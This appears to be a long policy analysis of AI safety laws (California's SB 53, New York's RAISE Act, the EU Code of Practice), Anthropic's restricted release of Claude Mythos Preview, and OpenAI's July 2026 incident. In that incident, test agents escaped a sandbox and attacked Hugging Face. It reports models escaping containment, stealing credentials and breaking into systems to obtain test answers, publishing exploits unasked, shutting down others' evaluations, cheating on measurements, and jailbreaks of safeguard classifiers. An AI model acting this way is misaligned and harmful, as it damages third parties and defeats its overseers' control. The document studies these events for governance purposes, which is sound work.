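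The court would have had little guidance on how to read the framework. In contract cases, judges often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, which would hurt OpenAI, but when they apply a law that punishes people, they often resolve ambiguity in the defendant's favor. A safety framework partly resembles both a contract and such a law, because the company writes it and the state attaches penalties to it. California's good-faith exception would help OpenAI against a charge of misleading the public, since the company could argue that it sincerely believed its interpretation. But the exception covers only statements, not the duty to comply with the framework, so a sincere misreading could still be a violation.

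OpenAI could have avoided most of this by clarifying the sentence before the launch, as its critics said it should have. Under SB 53, it could have added the autonomy condition, released the model the next day, and published the new text with a justification within a month. The act sets no standard for the quality of the justification. So the law gives a developer a strong reason to keep its framework and its conduct consistent, but the developer can do this by changing either one.

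The Midas Project made a simpler accusation in September 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, covers four areas of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in the framework that it would assess each new model in all four areas and give it a risk tier from one to three in each. OpenAI then published system cards for two versions of GPT-5.6 and for Astra without mentioning the tiers. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

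OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra that framework's highest cyber rating. But as the Midas Project pointed out, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. This accusation depends much less on interpretation than the one about Codex. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it did not follow its framework. If it assigned them privately, it has a stronger case that it complied, but it would still have to explain why it left them out of the public summaries.

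### Where a developer can promise little

SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to dangerous capabilities but does not define what level of danger is unacceptable. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company can set a high threshold, or describe its safeguards so vaguely that nobody could show it had failed to apply them. For example, it would be nearly impossible to prove that Anthropic had broken its new promise to "strongly consider" a pause, because the Attorney General would have to show that the company had not considered it strongly enough.

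The law may even encourage vagueness, because precise promises carry more legal risk than loose ones. OpenAI may also be able to limit that risk by having two frameworks. On the page introducing the newer one, the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI describes the older Preparedness Framework as including "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements", while the newer one focuses on specific regulatory obligations. If the state can enforce only the newer document, OpenAI could keep its more ambitious promises in the older one at less legal risk, though it would still be liable for misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it published them. There is also a harmless explanation for having two documents, since regulators ask for particular information in a particular form.

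A developer is also the first to interpret its own framework. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a case from August 2025, before SB 53 was in force. xAI had said that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and said that the threshold did not apply to coding models. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was more defensible because it had some basis in the text. But in both cases, when a model was ready to launch, the company announced an exception that readers had not known about.

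SB 53 sets no minimum standard for safeguards, so even a developer that keeps its promises may not be keeping people very safe. OpenAI's outside testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past one of the monitors it had built for the Codex launch, and found six universal jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that its layers of protection were sufficient together and went ahead with the launch. That judgment may well have been right, but SB 53 let OpenAI make it alone.

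The penalties are small too. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as a large developer, although fines for several violations could add up. For most of these companies, a public finding that they broke their own safety rules would probably hurt more than the fine. Customers might leave, and injured people might cite the finding in a negligence case.

California's approach still has some merit. Nobody yet knows how to write a reliable general test for a dangerous model, as OpenAI's difficulty in measuring autonomy shows, and a test written into law in 2025 might have been a bad one. The legislature had also passed a stronger bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Lawmakers then softened SB 53 after objections from the industry. A law that requires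 companies to be honest about their plans is easier to pass than one that dictates what the plans must contain, and it at least lets the public see which companies have promised very little.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks as well as assess them. Systemic risks are serious risks that could spread widely through society. The voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show how they do so.

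Under the Code, a developer identifies and analyses a model's systemic risks, then decides whether each one is acceptable. It must write down its criteria for this decision in advance, normally as measurable tiers of capability. The criteria must include a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the chance that tests have missed some of what the model can do. If the developer finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, or hold it back, and then assess the risk again before going ahead. The Code applies this requirement to development and use as well as to sale. METR (2025) provides a template that companies can adapt, drawn mainly from the Code, and makes the decision about acceptable risk a separate step.

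This would have changed the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI could still have said that the danger of misalignment depended on autonomy, but it would have needed to account for the weakness of its proxy tests when judging whether the risk was acceptable. A developer leaves very little margin if it says it has seen no evidence of an ability but doesn't consider its tests robust. The Code also requires every signatory to assess the same four risks that are in OpenAI's newer framework, so the company could not leave loss of control out of its European assessment just because its older framework has no category for it.

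The company still chooses the criteria. A developer that tolerates high risk could complete every step and release a model that most people would consider too dangerous. Unlike in California, a regulator can question that choice. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers did not exist when Codex launched in February. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt how far the powers reach when models escape from tests and enter other companies' systems.

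### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill than SB 53. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the developer's own policy said. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) contrasted that bill with California's, which had lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments of early 2026 dropped the prohibition and replaced most of the text with rules modelled on SB 53. The act now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial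 Services to oversee developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Reporting an incident to the state

A government is supposed to learn from incident reports when a company's safety plan has failed. The three laws set different deadlines for these reports and very different penalties for missing them.

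| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | The developer | The developer | The developer, which may not proceed if it finds a risk unacceptable |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

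The first big test of these rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of an internal evaluation and attacked Hugging Face's systems. California did not require OpenAI to report the attack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said it did not meet the law's threshold.

To meet the threshold, an event must be a critical safety incident. An event qualifies if death or bodily injury results from someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights, or from a developer losing control of a model. It also qualifies if a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. An event can also qualify without any injury if a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic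 risk, unless the deception takes place in an evaluation designed to bring it out.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains the result partly by that last exclusion, since the models were in a safety evaluation at the time. The exclusion is narrower than this suggests. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to bring out hacking, which is not obviously a test of whether a model will deceive its developer. Still, the models escaped through a software flaw, and it is hard to call that deception. The officials were probably right about the law, but this reflects the law's limits more than the seriousness of the attack. A model breaking into another company by itself is a useful warning even if nobody gets hurt, and a reporting system that requires injuries will miss many such warnings.

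The attack changed some minds about SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told KQED in July that the law was strong. By September he was saying Newsom should have accepted the original version. OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the act (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, and the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Only the legislature can widen the definition of a critical safety incident, because a governor's order can't rewrite a statute.

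The result was different under European law. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the attack. The act requires developers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" any serious incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes this duty and the Commission's reporting form. The Code specifically includes serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, so an attack like the one in July can count even if nobody died. It allows five days for a first report.

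A similar attack could also fall outside the European rules. The AI Act mainly covers models that companies offer on the European market. The models in the July attack included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released, and a more capable unreleased model. If a company's models attack someone during a test and the company never intends to sell any of them in Europe, the case for a duty to report is much weaker. This gap will matter more if developers start keeping their strongest models for internal use.

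It is also unclear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report about a later incident known as RubyGems, though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. By November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reports (Uuk, 2026). Until the Commission says which incidents count, companies will keep deciding for themselves. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes this as the general situation after such breakouts, with companies deciding how, when and what to report.

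California and the EU both try to reduce the risk a company takes by reporting an incident. The Commission states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. These protections should make companies more willing to report, but California's exemption also keeps the details from most of the people who could use them. The state will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, beginning in 2027. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* adds that European rules do not require an independent investigation after a report. Neither reporting rule requires a developer to notify a company that the developer's model has attacked. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems itself, days before OpenAI worked out that its own models had carried it out.

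## Claude Mythos Preview and restricted release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The model was so good at breaking into software that the company gave access only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to restrict the release.

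### What the model could do

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Many people can find vulnerabilities but can't write exploits for them, and Anthropic's earlier models had the same limitation. Claude Opus 4.6, its best model before Mythos Preview, found plenty of flaws but almost always failed to exploit them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

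Anthropic researchers put a program and its source code on a computer with no internet connection and asked the model to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. To keep hundreds of copies from finding the same flaw, the researchers gave each one a different file, starting with the files that the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw. Another copy then filtered out trivial reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

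| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Complete takeovers of programs from about 1,000 open-source projects | 0 | 10 |
| Known flaws reproduced from a short description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |

The Firefox result overstates the danger to someone using the browser, because the test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines an attacker who has broken into one part of the program. Nearly every successful run also relied on the same two flaws. In outside tests, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the network had no active defences. The model failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

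Independent tests support Anthropic's main claim. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, reported a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen benchmarks and found a major advance in writing exploits. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier disputed a different claim, writing that Mythos was not better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Schneier and Epoch AI could both be right, since Epoch AI's benchmarks mostly measure exploits. If so, attackers could already find many of the same flaws with commercially available models, and withholding Mythos Preview mainly denied them a quick way to exploit those flaws.

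### The escape test

In one test, Anthropic put an early version of the model on an isolated computer that could reach only a few online services. A simulated user told it to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model built a multi-step exploit, gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of the exploit on several obscure but public websites, although nobody had asked it to.

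The model was following instructions when it escaped, so the posting is more worrying than this demonstration of capability because it is evidence of what the model might do on its own initiative. A careful security researcher keeps an exploit private until someone has fixed the flaw, but the model published one immediately. Anthropic pointed out that the isolated computer was separate from the system holding the model's weights, and that the model showed no ability to reach the company's internal systems. Anthropic attributed this and similar incidents to reckless attempts to complete a task, and saw nothing as severe from the final version.

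Anthropic's staff had been using early versions since 24 February. Before giving staff general access, the company held a 24-hour safety review, its first of this kind, which found no coherent hidden goals. Anthropic later admitted that it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it let staff use them. It recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations, including other people's. Restricting a release protects the public from dangerous customers but does little to limit what a model might do inside the company that built it.

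### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its programme for defenders Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it began with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It let partners use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests but did not block any, because a defender often has to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious.

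The programme was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have similar models within six to twelve months and might release them without protections. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, contrasted the restricted release with OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had been cautious because it did not know what GPT-2 might do, whereas Anthropic had specific exploits it could count.

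Giving selected organisations early access leaves most others waiting, even when the programme is well run. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need access to the most advanced tools. A small hospital had no say in whether Anthropic chose it. Anthropic answers that a fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, including those outside the programme. It had good reason to start with the new partners, because it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

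Each new partner is also another place someone could steal access from. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* cited Bloomberg reporting on attempts to use the model without authorisation within weeks of the announcement.

### How access widened

Anthropic wrote on 22 May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Claude Mythos Preview. On 2 June it repeated that it had yet to develop them. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Anthropic described its new safeguards as "robust enough for a general release".

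The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, like those Anthropic had used on Claude Opus 4 but much broader. When they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping records of all use for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards.

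Anthropic had evidence for its change of mind. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, although nobody in that test tried to bypass the classifiers. In a separate programme that paid outsiders to try to bypass them, more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak. However, the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic called breaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The company had been working on the safeguards for months, so a final round of good results could explain why its position changed in a single week. But Anthropic did not explain in the launch announcement what had changed since 2 June, and readers who had relied on its earlier statement had no way to find out.

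The release lasted three days. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the US government intervened because Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order covered them "whether inside or outside the United States". To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer.

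Anthropic argued that other capable models, including Opus 4.8, could have found the same vulnerability and written an exploit for it. If that is true, the incident added little to what attackers could already do. The incident still suggests that finding no universal jailbreak in testing gives only limited assurance, because an attacker may need only one useful answer. The government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had added more safeguards. Fable 5 returned the next day. Some users then complained that it blocked basic biology questions and more coding work than before.

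Anthropic tried a different kind of safeguard in August. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security tools that run the model in the background and return only a specific output, such as a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers never interact with the model directly, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. This is a sensible way to share a dangerous ability, but a list of flaws in someone else's software would also interest an attacker. Anthropic therefore still has to ensure that customers scan only code they are responsible for.

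Anthropic has since continued to offer one model with two levels of protection. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (September 2026) announced that Fable 5.1 was available to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to people in Anthropic's trusted access programmes. On 6 October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access for security professionals, who could apply for the one that suited their work. Six months earlier, it had limited access to a few dozen organisations that it chose itself.

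### How much to publish

The details of an exploit are an information hazard, meaning true information that can do harm when it spreads. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, so Carlini and colleagues described a few repaired flaws at length and the rest only in general terms.

This left outsiders unable to check most of the findings. As a partial remedy, the researchers published hashes of some of the reports and exploits they were holding back. A hash is a short code that anyone with a document can compute, but nobody can practically recover the text from it. Once Anthropic releases a report, readers can compute its hash and confirm that the company had that exact document in April. Until then, a hash proves very little, and the researchers acknowledged that, for all readers knew, the files behind the hashes could be empty.

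Schneier thought the "trust us" approach was a big problem, and he called Project Glasswing a "fantastic PR move". Announcing that a product is too powerful to sell advertises it, and Anthropic planned to charge partners for the model once their credits ran out. This commercial interest is a good reason for outside testing, but not for publishing the exploits. Evaluators with access to the model can check whether it is as capable as Anthropic claims, and attackers learn much less from a test score than from a published exploit.

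Some of what Anthropic published was useful to both sides. A bank could see from the jump from 2 Firefox exploits to 181 that it needed to hurry, while a criminal would learn little more than that this was possible. The description of the search method is harder to judge because people can also use the method with publicly available models. Carlini and colleagues encouraged defenders to do so, expecting it to uncover hundreds of flaws in some projects, but attackers could read the same advice. Publishing the description was probably still right, since the method was simple enough for a competent attacker to work out and many defenders had not started.

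Even a software fix can help attackers, because it shows them what was wrong. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview only the public identifier of a fixed flaw and a reference to the code change that fixed it, and the model wrote a working exploit by itself. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows. Someone who waits a month to install an update is therefore in more danger than before. The researchers' advice to issue and install fixes faster may have been the most useful part of the warning.

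### Where the comparison with software flaws fails

The security practice that OpenAI invoked for GPT-2, telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public, is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. After a private report, the maker usually has 90 days to fix the flaw before the finder makes it public. If the maker releases a fix sooner, the finder normally waits about 45 more days so that users can install it. Secrecy protects users while they have no defence, and the deadline stops the maker from ignoring the flaw.

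Anthropic followed this procedure for the flaws it found with Mythos Preview, but the model found them much faster than people could deal with them. In its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reported that the model had identified 6,202 apparently serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

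Their request was reasonable. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that, until a few months earlier, AI-written bug reports were mostly known for being worthless. Anyone could generate one easily, but a maintainer had to spend hours finding out that it was wrong. Anthropic therefore had people check most findings before reporting them, which made its reports better but slower.

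About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings, of which about a tenth had reached a maintainer and 202 had been fixed. Many of the others may be minor or mistaken, so the number of dangerous flaws still open is smaller than the total. But the procedure assumes that a maker who tries can fix a flaw within the deadline. If maintainers have more reports than they can handle, a strict deadline exposes their users without speeding up the fixes.

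The procedure hardly works for the model's ability to find and exploit flaws, because software makers can't patch that ability, just as locksmiths couldn't fix the master-key weakness that Shevlane and Dafoe described. Ninety days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model was just as capable, and other companies were closer to having one like it.

Anthropic also discovered the dangerous ability in its own product, so it had nobody to hand the problem to. An outside researcher who finds a flaw in a browser can report it and leave the repair to the browser's maker. The closest thing to a repair here is a safeguard on the model, which Anthropic has to supply. That safeguard does nothing about the danger from a rival's similar model, which Anthropic could only warn about.

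### What the people warned did

Software makers had the clearest duty to act, because they wrote the flawed code and could fix it. They already owed their users reasonable care before April, and the warning made it harder to argue that an old, obscure flaw was unlikely to matter. Several moved quickly. In April, Mozilla announced that it had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. By 22 May, according to Anthropic, Palo Alto Networks had put out a release with more than five times the usual number of fixes, Oracle was repairing flaws several times faster than before, and Microsoft expected its updates to keep growing.

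Open-source maintainers are in a weaker position. Many are unpaid volunteers who give their code away, usually under licences that disclaim liability, and it would be unfair to expect them to put everything else aside because a wealthy company can now produce bug reports faster. The businesses that build products on their work have more money and more to lose. Anthropic has also accepted some of this responsibility. In August it offered $35 million in credits to groups that help secure open-source software. The credits pay for the use of Claude, which can speed up the writing of fixes, but they do not pay volunteers for the time they spend reviewing those fixes.

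Banks depend on software that other companies write, so their part is mostly to install fixes quickly and watch for intruders. JPMorganChase was a partner from the start, and Anthropic reported that an unnamed partner bank had used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Marshall Bennett wrote in *Claude Mythos Preview*, a post on a security vendor's blog, that the announcement led to an emergency meeting between US regulators and the heads of the largest Wall Street banks. Such a meeting can spread the warning, but customers become safer only if banks change their practices and regulators check that they have.

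Other developers learned from the system card what their own future models might be able to do. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small group of companies. A developer that now sold such a model without safeguards could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable, because a competitor's system card had described it and could be used as evidence.

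Governments have a different role because only they can impose rules on every developer. Anthropic was discussing the model with US officials by April, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested it. The strongest action, the June order, came two months later and was too broad. It ended public access to Fable 5 but also cut off Mythos 5, the version for defenders. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Two months after a public warning, a government can reasonably be expected to have a narrower response ready, with standards published in advance. By July the US was at least acting earlier, having required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release.

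### Whether a warning passes responsibility on

Some of the responsibility moves to the people who receive a warning. Anthropic did not write the flaws in OpenBSD or Firefox, and it cannot install updates on a hospital's computers. If it privately reports a flaw, the maker publishes a fix, and a large company doesn't install it for six months, most people would blame that company for much of the damage when an attacker gets in. If recipients bore no responsibility, a warning would give them little reason to act, and they are often the only people who can.

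But the argument depends on what each recipient of a warning knew and could do. A maintainer who reads a general announcement that AI can find old flaws still does not know which line of code to change, and most of Anthropic's findings had not reached a maintainer five months later. A patient whose records are on a hospital's computers can do nothing about the flaws.

Anthropic also controls the models that add to the danger, deciding who can use them, which requests they answer and how closely it monitors customers. Its warning does not excuse carelessness in these decisions. If a criminal had used Fable 5 to attack a bank in June, the bank might have been liable for failing to update its software, but a court could still have asked whether the classifiers were good enough to justify the release. Anthropic's statement a week earlier that it had not yet developed such safeguards would have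 been an obvious piece of evidence.

One party can become responsible for a harm without relieving another, and courts often hold more than one party liable for the same injury. The bank's duty to secure its systems and Anthropic's duty to control its model can therefore both apply. Anthropic's conduct in April fits this view better than the idea that a warning transfers the duty to those warned. It warned everyone and still withheld the model, which would have been unnecessary if the warning had been enough.

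## The Hugging Face attack and the warnings before it

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had already told the public that its models were becoming better hackers and more likely to overstep their instructions. OpenAI staff had seen early signs of the same behaviour in May, June and the first week of July, but the tests continued with only a short break.

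### The attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It ran the models as agents, each working alone on its task with tools such as a command line. OpenAI had turned off many of its usual safeguards so that refusals would not lower the scores, and relied on isolation instead. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages.

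Some agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get onto the internet. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. This was a loss-of-control incident, in which a model acts outside the limits its developer set without being told to. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

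According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July. They took full control of at least one machine, collected keys to several internal systems, and copied some private data and four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several groups of servers. ThreatCluster's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* reports more than 17,000 recorded actions. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Such tampering could have spread the damage much further.

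The attack also reached other organisations, including a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI found that agents had used login details exposed online to enter four accounts on four other services. On 19 July, agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

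An internal research model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, played a smaller part, though one Sol agent repeated the break-in on another Hugging Face server.

### A timeline

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What OpenAI told the public | What its staff saw or did | The agents and Hugging Face |
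|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | It is planning as though each new model could reach High cyber capability | | |
| Late May 2026 | | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents swap notes and files through the package service |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 cannot carry out complete attacks on hardened targets | | Agents gain administrator control of the package service |
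| 27 June | | An alert goes off, and on-call staff let the test continue | |
| 1 July | An engineer warns a conference about overzealous models | | |
| 5–6 July | | Staff discover the takeover and rebuild the service | |
| 7 July | | Hacking tests resume | |
| 8 July | | | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July | The final GPT-5.6 system card repeats the June claim | | |
| 11–13 July | | | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them |
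| 16 July | | | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | | A new alert leads staff to connect their tests with the intrusion | Agents break into OpenAI's own systems |
| 21 July | Its models carried out the attack | | |

### What OpenAI had published

The earliest of these warnings was OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). OpenAI reported that its models' score on a set of hacking puzzles had risen from 27% to 76% in three months, and expected the trend to continue. It listed the precautions it relied on, including hardened infrastructure, monitoring and "egress controls", which limit the traffic that can leave a network. OpenAI was mainly writing about people who might misuse its models, but egress controls, the kind of control that failed in July, also help to contain a model that nobody is misusing.

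OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) has the most relevant evidence. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a High rating for cyber capability and found that it went beyond users' intentions more often than its predecessor. In one case, when a job could not read its files, the model searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine without the user's authorisation. METR caught the model cheating too often to consider its measurement of the model's abilities robust. OpenAI attributed much of this behaviour to greater persistence and stressed that the overall rates were low.

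A careful reader could have combined these findings and worried about a model that is skilled at hacking and ignores limits when it gets stuck. But OpenAI's headline finding was that in testing the models were "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) repeated this two days before agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. Seven weeks later, OpenAI wrote that the incident had shown agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments".

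The earlier statement may still have been accurate, because it was about the GPT-5.6 models and a different model did most of the damage. OpenAI had also tested GPT-5.6 mainly on widely used software, such as browsers, and not on a live company's network. Outsiders had a system card for the model OpenAI was releasing, but the greater danger came from one it kept for internal research. The summaries of internal risk that California requires go to a state office, so Hugging Face would not have learned of this danger from them.

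The engineer's talk came closer to describing the attack. The Stack reports that Abhishek Bhardwaj, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the AI Engineer World's Fair that models "might try to help you in an overzealous fashion" and take full control of a computer to do it. He recommended running each agent inside its own small virtual machine, which makes escape harder. On 20 July OpenAI required this design throughout the research environment involved in the attack, which suggests that some tests had been running without it. But stronger isolation would not have been enough, because the agents got out through a service that OpenAI had deliberately let them use.

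### What staff saw

The trouble began with tasks that agents could not complete. On 12 May an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on the package service asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. By 26 May agents had also used the service to get onto the internet, and around then an internal team noticed some of this activity. OpenAI's later investigation found that on 26 May agents had also used login keys exposed online to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, and it is unclear whether anyone at the company knew about the repository at the time.

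On 27 June a security tool detected an agent probing the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. They had not discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service the evening before.

They found out on 5 July, largely because the agents had knocked out the service by overloading it. OpenAI took the service offline the same day, rebuilt it, fixed the known flaws and reported the main flaw to JFrog, the software's developer. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand how much the agents' communication mattered. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

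Two employees had raised a broader concern months earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report of 29 September, describes emails in which they told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response, according to the passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). The Stack also cites a Financial Times report that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

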